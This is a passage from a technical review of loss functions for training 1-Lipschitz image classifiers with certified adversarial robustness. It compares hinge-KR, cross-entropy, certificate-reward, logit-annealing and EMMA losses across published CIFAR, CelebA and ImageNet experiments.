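which has the same minimisers as the class-mean form with hinge weight α/(1 − α).

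The printed training logs match these formulas. In the last epoch of *Demo 2*, which uses deel-lip with α = 10, the KR estimate is 0.9859, the hinge loss is 0.0165 and the total is −0.8207, which equals −0.9859 + 10 × 0.0165 up to rounding. DEEL's *Example 3*, a torchlip notebook on separating the handwritten digits 0 and 8, uses α = 0.98. Its final test loss is −0.1253 with a KR estimate of 6.61. The KR part contributes −0.02 × 6.61 = −0.132, which leaves a mean hinge loss of about 0.007. With the same values, the deel-lip formula would give a loss near −6.6.

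| Class-mean form (deel-lip) | torchlip | Per-example form, two balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 50 |

Near the top of the torchlip range, going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the hinge weight relative to the KR term. Copying 0.98 into deel-lip would reduce that relative weight from 49 to 0.98.

The defaults differ too. The default setting is 10 for deel-lip's multi-class loss. In torchlip, it is 0.9 for the softmax loss, equivalent to a hinge weight of 9, and 1.0 for the log-sum-exp loss, which removes the KR term.

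In the documented two-class formula, the margin parameter m is the score required on each side of zero, which leaves a gap of 2m between the classes. A comment in *Demo 2* describes the same parameter as the margin "between the values of f for each class", which suggests a gap of m. A short test shows which margin and which hinge-KR convention an installed version uses. The hinge loss of a single input with score 0 equals the margin that the code enforces on each side of zero. For a balanced pair with scores s and −s well past the margin, the hinge-KR loss is −2s in the class-mean convention and −2s(1 − α) in the torchlip convention.

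### The training procedure

1. Fix the pixel scale, since m is a distance in the units of the network's input. *Example 3* divides pixel values by 255 and uses m = 1. A comment in its code gives the resulting range as −1 to 1, but it is 0 to 1. On a range of −1 to 1 all distances would double, and m = 1 would correspond to half the change to the image. If a pipeline divides each colour channel by a different standard deviation, the safe way to convert a radius back to pixel units is to multiply it by the smallest one.

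2. Build the layers and choose how to normalise the last one. Serrurier and colleagues apply spectral normalisation and then 15 Björck steps to each weight matrix. For convolutions they divide by an estimated factor that, as they note, is not a strict upper bound. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, the estimate is 2.94 and the strict factor is 3. Over the six convolutions of their CIFAR-10 network, the shortfall compounds to as much as 35%, so a strict certificate could be smaller by that factor. In torchlip's *FrobeniusLinear* layer, the default gives each output its own unit-length row, which requires the divisor 2 in the certificate. The alternative setting scales the whole matrix to Frobenius norm 1, so the full output vector is 1-Lipschitz and the divisor is √2, but with ten equal rows each has a length of only 0.32.

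3. Set m from the target radius e. With separately normalised outputs, m must be at least e for the one-against-all form and 2e for the runner-up form. If the whole output vector is 1-Lipschitz, the values are e/√2 and √2 e. Copying m between forms changes the target. Serrurier and colleagues used m = 2.12 on MNIST to match Li and colleagues, whose margin of 2.12 guarantees a radius of 1.5. In the one-against-all form, it guarantees 2.12.

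4. Choose α by a sweep, for instance doubling it each time, and compare plain and certified accuracy. Serrurier and colleagues used α = 50 throughout. Béthune and colleagues kept m = 20 on pixel values from 0 to 256 and varied only α. In the runner-up form that margin guarantees a radius of 10 on their scale, while they measured certified accuracy at 36, so the KR term had to supply the rest.

5. Adjust the learning rate to α. Béthune and colleagues note that doubling the cross-entropy scale doubles the gradient, so the learning rate should halve, and that α has a similar effect. Their rates ran from 0.05 for low values to 0.001 for high ones. They used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. A large α also concentrates the gradient on the few inputs short of the margin, which makes it noisier from batch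 to batch. In torchlip's convention the gradient on one score stays bounded: with n inputs per class, it is (1 − α/2)/n short of the margin and (1 − α)/n past it.

6. Track the KR and hinge terms separately, and continue until the KR term levels off. In *Example 3*, test accuracy was 99.39% after the first pass through the data and 99.39% after the tenth. Over the same period the KR estimate on the test set rose from 2.33 to 6.61, so the mean signed certificate nearly tripled, from about 1.2 to 3.3.

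## Experiments that change only the loss

The derivations so far concern the best possible 1-Lipschitz function for each loss. A trained network has a fixed size and learns from a limited number of images, so it can be much worse than that function. The most direct way to see what a loss does in practice is to train the same network on the same images several times, changing only the loss.

### Detecting eyeglasses

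Serrurier and colleagues ran such a comparison in the paper that introduced the hinge-KR loss. Their largest images, at 128 × 128 pixels, came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to detect eyeglasses, which 38% of the faces wear, and the training and test sets have 16,914 images each. They trained a network with fifteen convolutional layers three times, with cross-entropy, with the hinge loss at m = 1, and with the hinge-KR loss at m = 1 and α = 50. All three versions had orthogonalised layers, sorting activations and the same optimiser settings. A fourth network had the same layer sizes but used ReLU, had no Lipschitz constraint and was trained adversarially, so its results reflect several differences at once.

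They then attacked 500 test images in three ways. The fast gradient method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the allowed distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Distance | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Hinge-KR | Adversarial training |
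|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.51 | 97.2 | 96.07 | 98.04 |
| FGSM | 2 | 81.40 | 86.79 | 87.44 | 90.52 |
| FGSM | 5 | 43.90 | 37.70 | 64.01 | 82.96 |
| PGD | 2 | 84.17 | 88.65 | 88.75 | 81.98 |
| PGD | 5 | 48.02 | 34.90 | 69.79 | 61.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 79.02 | 80.80 | 88.62 | 32.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 32.81 | 29.46 | 56.44 | 13.17 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 spread evenly over an image of this size changes each value by 0.023, or about 6 of the 255 brightness levels.

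The hinge-KR network is 1.1 points less accurate than the hinge network on clean images but keeps far more of its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Sampling error cannot explain the gap under that attack. Seven of the eight Carlini-Wagner figures are exact multiples of 1/448, so the attack probably ran on seven batches of 64 images, which would make the standard error of each figure at most 2.4 points. The 0.1-point difference between the two networks under PGD at distance 2 is noise.

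Adversarial training has the highest accuracy against FGSM at both distances, with 82.96% at distance 5 compared with 64.01% for the next best. Serrurier and colleagues attribute this to its being designed against that attack. But an attacker can choose any method, so a network's true accuracy at a given distance is at most its lowest figure in the table. At distance 2, this upper bound is 32% for adversarial training, 79% for cross-entropy, 81% for the hinge loss and 87% for hinge-KR.

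A classifier that always answers "no eyeglasses" is right on 62% of the test images, and no attack can change its answer. At distance 5, it would beat all four networks under the Carlini-Wagner attack, including the hinge-KR network, which scores 56.44%. Some of the networks' accuracy at this distance may come from favoring the larger class, but the paper doesn't break the results down by class. The results at distance 2 are better evidence for the hinge-KR loss. Its lead over the hinge loss there is 8 points under the strongest attack on the hinge network and nearly zero under PGD.

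With one output and m = 1, the hinge loss stops acting on an image once its certificate reaches 1, but the attacks went up to distances of 2 and 5. The KR term keeps widening certificates beyond 1, so the hinge-KR network should do better at those distances. A hinge network with a larger m might have narrowed the gap, but Serrurier and colleagues tried only one value on this dataset. They list no scale for cross-entropy, which suggests they left it at the default of 1.

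All these numbers come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack can only overestimate true robustness. The table shows a sign of overestimation. PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as the single step of FGSM, but its effect was smaller in five of the six comparisons on the 1-Lipschitz networks. Either PGD was poorly tuned or the two attacks ran on different images.

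Certificates would avoid the problem, since a two-class network needs only its own score. But the paper reports no certified accuracy on CelebA, and it couldn't have reported a strict one, because its normalising factor for convolutions is only an estimate, as the previous section explained. With the layer sizes listed for this network, the shortfall could compound to a factor of 2.7 over fifteen convolutions, compared with 1.35 for the six-convolution CIFAR-10 network, though only if the weights were arranged in a very particular way. The attack results don't depend on the bound.

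### Digits and small photographs

The same paper plots accuracy against attack size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack, run on 2,000 test images, was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. DeepFool was chosen because none of the compared methods had been built to resist it. The hinge-KR networks were the most robust on both datasets, beating cross-entropy throughout and the hinge loss at the same value of m.

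With ten classes, the same value of m sets different targets for the two groups of networks, because the hinge networks used the loss of Li and colleagues and the hinge-KR networks used the one-against-all form. The hinge-KR networks were therefore trained for a radius at least 1.4 times as large, which would by itself explain some of their advantage on large attacks. The CelebA comparison does not have this problem because it has only one output.

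Serrurier and colleagues also trained 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU and cross-entropy. The smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks did well, but the deeper CelebA network failed to converge, as one would expect if each ReLU layer loses part of the gradient.

### Sweeping each loss on CIFAR-10

If you compare losses at only one setting each, you can't tell a better loss from a better setting. Béthune and colleagues make this point about robustness methods in general and recommend comparing whole curves. To draw one, you train a network many times with different settings and plot the clean accuracy of each result against its certified accuracy. The useful points are those that no other setting beats on both measures, and they form the Pareto front.

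They drew the front for a small convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs per run with random flips, crops and colour changes. They varied the scale τ of cross-entropy, the margin of the hinge loss, and the hinge weight α of the hinge-KR loss, whose margin they held at 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 256. They measured certified accuracy at a distance of 36 on that scale, or about 36/255 on a scale of 0 to 1.

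They describe a single front for the architecture. Changing the settings of any of the three losses moves the network along it, from low accuracy with large certificates to high accuracy with small ones. The 88.2% clean accuracy mentioned in the background section is at the high-accuracy end. They don't rank the three losses along the front. They say that cross-entropy is not necessarily the best choice and that margin-based losses have appealing properties, but they base this on theory, such as the finite VC dimension of classifiers with a margin, rather than on those losses reaching a better front. The single front is weaker support for the hinge-KR loss than the eyeglasses experiment seems to give, since it suggests that much of the difference between losses at fixed settings comes from where each setting sits on the front.

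Fixing m at 20 also limits the comparison. As α grows, the hinge-KR loss approaches the hinge loss with that margin, so the sweep cannot reach any higher accuracy that a smaller margin would have allowed.

A second set of runs in the same paper uses one loss, cross-entropy, and changes only its scale τ between rows. The network had 1.6 million parameters and was trained without data augmentation, so accuracy is much lower. The columns marked "attacked" give accuracy under PGD.

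| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Attacked, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Attacked, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 33.5 | 37.3 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 36.2 | 43.6 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 50.2 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
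| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 46.2 | 2.0 | 38.8 |

Clean accuracy rises with τ throughout the table. Certified accuracy rises and then falls, peaking at τ = 2 for radius 36/255, τ = 1 for 72/255 and τ = 0.5 for 108/255. A sweep that reports a single radius, as the three-loss comparison does in its main figure, can therefore favour a setting that does worse at another radius. A comparison of losses could have the same problem. Béthune and colleagues also plotted fronts for the average certificate and the mean signed certificate, and these had different shapes from the first front.

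At the top of the curve, raising τ from 4 to 8 adds 0.7 points of clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at 36/255 by 12 points.

In the "attacked" columns, accuracy under PGD is highest at τ = 4 for the two smaller radii and at τ = 2 for the largest, two to four times the values that maximise certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, certified and attacked accuracy are 2.5 points apart at τ = 0.25 and 22 points apart at τ = 8. At low τ, cross-entropy is close to the KR loss, whose minimisers have slope 1 between matched points, so it makes sense that the certificates there are close to the true distances. The gap at higher τ is a reason for caution about the eyeglasses table, which ranks losses by attacks alone. Attacked accuracy depends on how far the boundary is from the image, while a certificate also depends on how steeply the score rises, so a loss may improve one more than the other.

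### How far the curve depends on data, size and chance

Béthune and colleagues repeated the τ sweep on random subsets of the training images. The best clean accuracy came from τ = 2 on 2% of CIFAR-10 (1,000 images) and from τ = 8 on the full set. The best certified accuracy at 36/255 came from τ = 1 or below on up to a quarter of the data, and from τ = 2 on half of it or more. Some of these gaps are under a point, about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test images, but the shift towards larger τ is consistent. More training data makes it possible to use a loss that puts more weight on errors. A setting tuned on one dataset size may not suit another, which matters for systems that add millions of generated images.

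On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, widening the convolutional layers shifted the front towards both higher accuracy and a higher mean signed certificate. So a comparison of losses makes sense only if the networks are the same size, and a result from a network with 0.4 million parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

Chance is harder to assess, because each point in the sweeps is a single run with no error bars. The best evidence comes from another Fashion-MNIST experiment, in which twelve networks trained for 200 epochs at a fixed τ and then for 200 more while τ was gradually doubled or halved. One network started at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, and both ended at τ = 2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. The final τ, rather than the starting one, seems to determine the result.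 That makes it less likely that random variation produced the overall shape of the curves. Judging gaps of a point or so between two losses would still require repeated runs of each.

### Certified on meaningless labels

The random-label test on CIFAR-100 mentioned in the background section also compared two losses. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a normalised output layer, and it trained for 250 epochs with each loss. The figures are shares of the training images.

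| Loss | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 256 | 0.999 | 0.382 | 0.021 |
| Hinge-KR, α = 256, m = 36/255 | 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

On validation images both networks scored 1%, which is what guessing among 100 classes gives, and their certified accuracy was zero.

A network can hold a certificate for a meaningless label because a certificate concerns only the stability of the answer. The nearest-neighbour function from the section on the hinge loss provides one for any labelling, with a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest image with another label. If two images with different labels are both correctly classified and certified at 36/255, the balls of that radius around them cannot overlap, so the images are at least 72/255, or 0.28, apart. The hinge-KR result shows that nearly all pairs among 91% of the training images are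 at least this far apart. This describes the spacing of photographs in pixel space and does not show whether the network has learned to recognise anything.

The two losses fit the labels equally well, but their certificates differ because cross-entropy's gradient nearly vanishes while the true score's lead is still small. With τ = 256, once the true score leads all 99 others by 0.05, the gradient of cross-entropy on that image has fallen to about 0.03% of its maximum. A lead of 0.05 certifies a radius of at most 0.035, a quarter of 36/255. In the hinge-KR loss, the hinge term keeps its full weight until the lead reaches 0.14, and the KR term continues to favour larger leads after that. A smaller τ would have given cross-entropy larger certificates, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The experiment tests whether 1-Lipschitz networks can memorise, and ranking the two losses would require a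 sweep over τ.

Béthune and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of each network as 1.002 using power iteration, which approximates the largest singular value of each layer by repeated multiplication. Brau and colleagues point out that power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certificate. The figure of 1.002 is therefore an estimate rather than a proven bound, though an error of a fraction of a percent would hardly change the table.

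### Newer losses on larger networks

Recent comparisons with the architecture and data held fixed have mostly concerned variants of cross-entropy. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of 1-Lipschitz network, their own BRONet and the earlier LiResNet, with and without a new loss. The networks have between 37 and 98 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the network in the three-loss sweep.

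Their logit annealing loss for one image is

−T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the softmax probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. They set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The offset makes the network earn a lead before the loss becomes small, much as m does in the hinge loss. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss of images that already have a comfortable lead. With a single competing class, the loss is 1.47 at a margin of 0, 0.36 at a margin of 1 and 0.02 at a margin of 2. Without the factor it would still be 0.52 at a margin of 2. The annealed loss is therefore close to a smooth version of the hinge loss.

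The table shows how many percentage points each figure changed when the new loss replaced the old one, with the same network and data.

| Network and training data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 and 4 million generated images | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
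| BRONet-M, CIFAR-100 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 and 1 million generated images | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet and 2 million generated images | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the new loss raises certified accuracy at small radii and lowers it at large ones, so it mostly moves the network along its trade-off curve between accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, it raises certified accuracy at every radius, and the curve appears to move outwards. The gains on CIFAR-100 are mostly within a percentage point. The figures for networks trained without generated images are averages of three runs, but averaging doesn't remove the error from a test set of 10,000 images. Lai and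 colleagues tuned the settings of their loss on a smaller network, and the comparison doesn't show how much the baseline was tuned.

None of these changes exceeds 2.1 points, while changing τ alone moved certified accuracy at 36/255 by 14 points in the small CIFAR-10 network. Extra data also had more effect than the loss. Adding generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%, and the new loss did not raise it further.

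Lai and colleagues justify annealing by arguing that a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin, so training should use its limited capacity where it helps. Brau and colleagues make the same point more generally, calling such losses "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". The premise is sound, since the signed scores of two opposite images can't add up to more than the distance between them. The theorem offered in its support is much weaker. Under the theorem, the average margin loss is at least the error rate minus twice a measure of capacity, and that capacity is bounded by the average length of the images divided by a margin scale. A CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has a length of at least 27.7, so with a margin scale of 1 the theorem only guarantees that the loss is above some large negative number, which we already know because the loss is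 never negative.

Lai and colleagues compare certified radii in detail for a close relative of the hinge-KR loss, but not for the hinge-KR loss itself. The relative is certificate regularisation, which Sahil Singla and others proposed in 2022 and which adds −γ max(0, margin) to cross-entropy. For correctly classified images, this term rewards extra margin at a constant rate, as the KR term does. It has no effect on misclassified images, whereas the hinge-KR loss pushes hardest on images below the hinge margin. Lai and colleagues measured the certified radii on CIFAR-100 under three losses.

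| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

The constant reward raised the median radius, but it also spread the radii out and lengthened the upper tail, so much of the extra margin went to images that already had plenty. The derivations predict this for a term that rewards every unit of margin equally. Annealing gave a higher median with less spread, and its certified accuracy was the highest of the three at radii from 0 to 0.6. That counts against a large KR term if the goal is certified accuracy at 36/255, but perhaps not if the goal is a high average certificate, because the long tail adds to the mean. The published statistics give only the median, so the means can't be compared.

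## What published certified systems show

Between 2019 and 2026, the leading 1-Lipschitz image classifiers moved from the hinge loss to variants of cross-entropy. The newer losses include the hinge margin as an offset but not the KR term, although a closely related term was used for a time.

### From the hinge loss to cross-entropy

Li and colleagues trained their 2019 convolutional networks with the hinge loss, using the margins of 0.71 and 2.12 discussed earlier. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) builds orthogonal convolutions differently, by turning an unconstrained matrix B into the orthogonal matrix (I − B + Bᵀ)(I + B − Bᵀ)⁻¹ separately for each spatial frequency of the image. Brau and colleagues list this paper among the works that used the hinge loss. The paper's large network, with 21 million parameters, reached 74.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10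 and certified accuracies of 61.4%, 46.4% and 32.1% at radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy was 29.2% at the smallest radius.

One argument for cross-entropy is that it sends a gradient to every class score. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that the runner-up hinge loss sends one to only two scores, however many other classes are close behind. But cross-entropy's gradient fades once the true class has a modest lead, and a 1-Lipschitz network needs large leads for its certificates.

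### A reward for large certificates

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, dealt with the fading gradient by subtracting the certificate from cross-entropy. Their first version was

cross-entropy − γ × margin/√2.

The second term is γ/√2 times the KR part of the runner-up loss, so this was cross-entropy plus a KR term. They found that it put too much weight on misclassified images and left the certificates of correctly classified images small. They therefore kept the reward only for correct predictions, which gives the certificate regularisation of the previous section:

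cross-entropy − γ max(0, margin/√2).

The hinge-KR loss gives the most weight to images short of the margin. With the clipped reward, the gradient instead jumps up by γ/√2 as soon as an image is classified correctly. For example, with one competing class and γ = 0.5, a barely correct image has a gradient of 0.85, which a misclassified image reaches only if it is wrong by a margin of at least 1.76. The clipped-reward loss is therefore not convex in the margin, and the derivation of the transport dual for the hinge-KR loss does not apply to it.

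The paper's tables isolate the effect of this loss because the last row for each network adds only the reward. Averaged over eight LipConvNet depths from 5 to 40 layers, the reward changed CIFAR-10 certified accuracy by +0.7, +2.7 and +4.7 points at the three radii, and clean accuracy by −0.9. On CIFAR-100, the changes were +0.4, +0.9 and +1.3, with −0.3 on clean accuracy. The reward mostly helps at large radii, as one would expect from a term that keeps widening margins already adequate for small radii. The paper gives γ as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in others, so the reward's strength is uncertain.

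The abstract reports a gain of 5.81 points at 108/255 and a loss of 0.29 points of clean accuracy. This result is for the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 and combines two changes, the reward and a new activation that is a learnable generalisation of sorting in pairs. The activation added 1.4 points at 108/255 and 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The reward added the other 4.4 points at 108/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point.

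On CIFAR-100, changing the last layer helped far more than changing the loss. Singla and colleagues kept the rows of the last weight matrix at unit length but no longer required them to be orthogonal, and used the certificate based on row distances from the background section. In the 15-layer network, this added 4.7 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while the reward term in the loss added 0.6.

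The main tables do not compare the reward with cross-entropy at a retuned scale. In the previous section's sweep, lowering the scale τ from 8 to 4 had an effect similar to the reward's. That sweep used a different and much smaller network, but it suggests that retuning cross-entropy alone might have given some of the reward's benefit.

### Cross-entropy with an offset

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, put the margin inside cross-entropy instead. They subtract an offset u from the true class's score and divide all scores by a temperature t before applying the softmax. In terms of the true score F_y and the other scores F_j, the loss is

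t log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp((u − (F_y − F_j))/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes max(0, u − margin), the runner-up hinge loss with margin parameter u. As t grows, the gradient approaches −(1 − 1/q) on the true score and 1/q on each other score, where q is the number of classes. This raises the true score relative to the average wrong score, as the KR part of the one-against-all loss does. Changing t therefore moves the offset cross-entropy between the hinge loss and a KR loss. Unlike the hinge-KR loss, the offset cross-entropy can't combine a sharp corner at the margin with a constant reward beyond it.

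AOL layers rescale the columns of each weight matrix so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The largest AOL network has 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, lower than the Cayley network, and 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 108/255. That is a drop of 23 points, compared with 43 for the Cayley network. In the small-network sweep, certified accuracy also fell slowly with radius under low-scale cross-entropy, so the loss settings are a plausible cause of the smaller drop, but the AOL network also differs in its layers and size (136 million parameters).

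### The case against rewarding margins without limit

Lai and colleagues replaced the certificate reward with logit annealing, which multiplies the offset cross-entropy by the annealing factor from the previous section. They make two arguments against the reward, one about capacity and one about gradients.

The capacity argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 once the margin reaches τ, and falls linearly in between. If τ is the largest margin in the data and γ = 1/τ, the average reward term equals the average ramp loss minus 1. (Their version of the reward omits the factor 1/√2.) Their lower bound on the ramp loss therefore applies to the reward as well, but it is too loose to be informative for CIFAR-10 images, as the previous section explained. Their measurements are better evidence, since no training image had a margin above 2.0, even with a larger γ. Limited capacity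 seems to have kept the margins from growing further.

The gradient argument is partly an artefact of how Lai and colleagues measure the gradient. They plot it against p, the softmax probability of the true class, and find that for the reward it goes to infinity as p approaches 1, which they say would swamp the other images in a batch. But a network's weights receive the gradient through the scores. With one competing class, the derivative of p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which goes to zero at the rate that cancels the infinity, so the gradient on the margin is γ for every correctly classified image.

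A weaker form of the objection holds. Cross-entropy's gradient fades as the margin grows while the reward's does not, so images that already have large margins get a large share of the total gradient. The table shows the gradients of five losses with respect to the margin, with one competing class. Each is relative to its value at a margin of 0.2, the margin needed for a certified radius of 36/255.

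| Loss | Margin −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.62 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate reward, γ = 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Offset cross-entropy, u = 2, t = 0.75 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Logit annealing, same u and t, β = 5 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Hinge-KR per example, m = 0.71, α = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An image with a margin of 2 has 59% of the influence of a borderline image under the certificate reward, but only 9% under the hinge-KR loss. The criticism of unlimited rewards is therefore weaker for the hinge-KR loss with a large α, and stronger for the KR loss alone. The other criticism about gradients, that the reward switches on abruptly when an image becomes correct, does not apply to the KR term because its gradient is the same for every image.

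The capacity critique does not affect the main argument for the KR term, which is that it guarantees a slope of 1 between matched points. Annealing removes that guarantee for images far from the boundary so that training can focus more on images close to the certification threshold.

Lai and colleagues tested three losses on one LipConvNet with ten layers of their own orthogonal type. The table gives accuracy in percent.

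| Dataset and loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with certificate reward | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100, logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with certificate reward | 38.5 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

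On CIFAR-100, the reward improves on plain cross-entropy by roughly half as much as annealing does. Across 16 pairings of layer type, width and dataset, annealing beat the reward by an average of 0.6 points at a radius of 36/255 and 0.3 points at 108/255, and it was never worse at the smaller radius.

Even these small gaps may overstate the benefit of annealing, because Lai and colleagues chose its settings on a ten-layer LipConvNet trained on CIFAR-100, the design and dataset in the upper half of the table, but used the setting already recommended for these networks for the reward. The annealing factor itself seems to matter little. Raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.24 points and lowered it by 1.1 points at 108/255. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy probably comes from the offset and temperature, which Prach and Lampert had already introduced.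 None of these comparisons includes the hinge-KR loss.

### The loss behind billion-parameter networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters. It replaced convolutions with shifts of the feature map and updated the orthogonal matrices directly, without a parameterisation. It used the EMMA loss from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). Lai and colleagues also use EMMA, alongside annealing, to control the first layer of BRONet.

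EMMA raises the scores of the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy, by amounts that adapt during training up to a maximum radius. Adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax output, so raising all the wrong scores by c is the same as lowering the true score by c. If the amounts were fixed and equal, EMMA would be cross-entropy with an offset. EMMA therefore keeps the hinge margin in smoothed form. It has no KR term, and once an image's lead is large, only the shrinking cross-entropy gradient pushes to increase it.

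The margin setting still has a large effect. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for test radii of 36/255 and 1, setting the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. If the output vector is 1-Lipschitz, these settings correspond to offsets of up to 0.30 and 2.12. The two-billion-parameter design reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with the first setting, and 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 with the second. Raising the target radius without changing the loss thus lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, far more than any switch between cross-entropy variants in the tables above.

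### A failure of the hinge loss on l-infinity distance networks

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest published case of the hinge loss training badly. They used l-infinity distance networks, in which each unit outputs the largest coordinate difference between its input and a stored vector, plus a bias. Such a network is 1-Lipschitz when the size of a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any one pixel, and its certified radius is half the margin.

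The original recipe for these networks used the hinge loss with a margin of 80/255, five times the 16/255 needed for the target radius of 8/255. After training on CIFAR-10, only 1.62% of training images had reached that margin, and the share was still below 2.5% after 4,000 epochs of training. The loss for nearly every image was therefore m − margin. As described earlier, the hinge loss then becomes a KR loss and the target radius no longer matters.

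Lowering the margin did not help, and at 48/255 or below even the certified accuracy on the training images got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they smooth the network early in training. The maximum has a very sparse gradient, so they start with a p-norm at p = 8 and raise p gradually to 1,000. At p = 8, their bound on the Lipschitz constant of a six-layer network is about 568. An image can then meet a small margin while lying very close to the decision boundary, and by the time the constant falls, the sparse gradients make this hard to correct.

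Their replacement is

λ × cross-entropy(s × scores) + min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/θ)),

where s is a learned scale, θ is the margin parameter, and λ decays towards zero as p grows. The second term is a hinge loss that stops at 1 for misclassified images. Between margins of 0 and θ, it has the same constant gradient as the certificate reward with γ/√2 = 1/θ, and it gives no gradient outside that range. So two groups independently removed misclassified images from the margin term and left them to cross-entropy.

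On the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%. Zhang and colleagues also dropped two tricks from the original training recipe, so the loss may not account for the whole gain, though they report that both terms of the loss were crucial. The result doesn't transfer directly to orthogonal networks under Euclidean distance, because those networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 throughout training.

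### When more than the loss changes

The table lists systems trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. Accuracies are in percent.

| System | Loss | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Hinge | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| Singla and colleagues, 20 layers | Cross-entropy with certificate reward | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| Prach and Lampert | Offset cross-entropy | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
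| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-L | Logit annealing with EMMA | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
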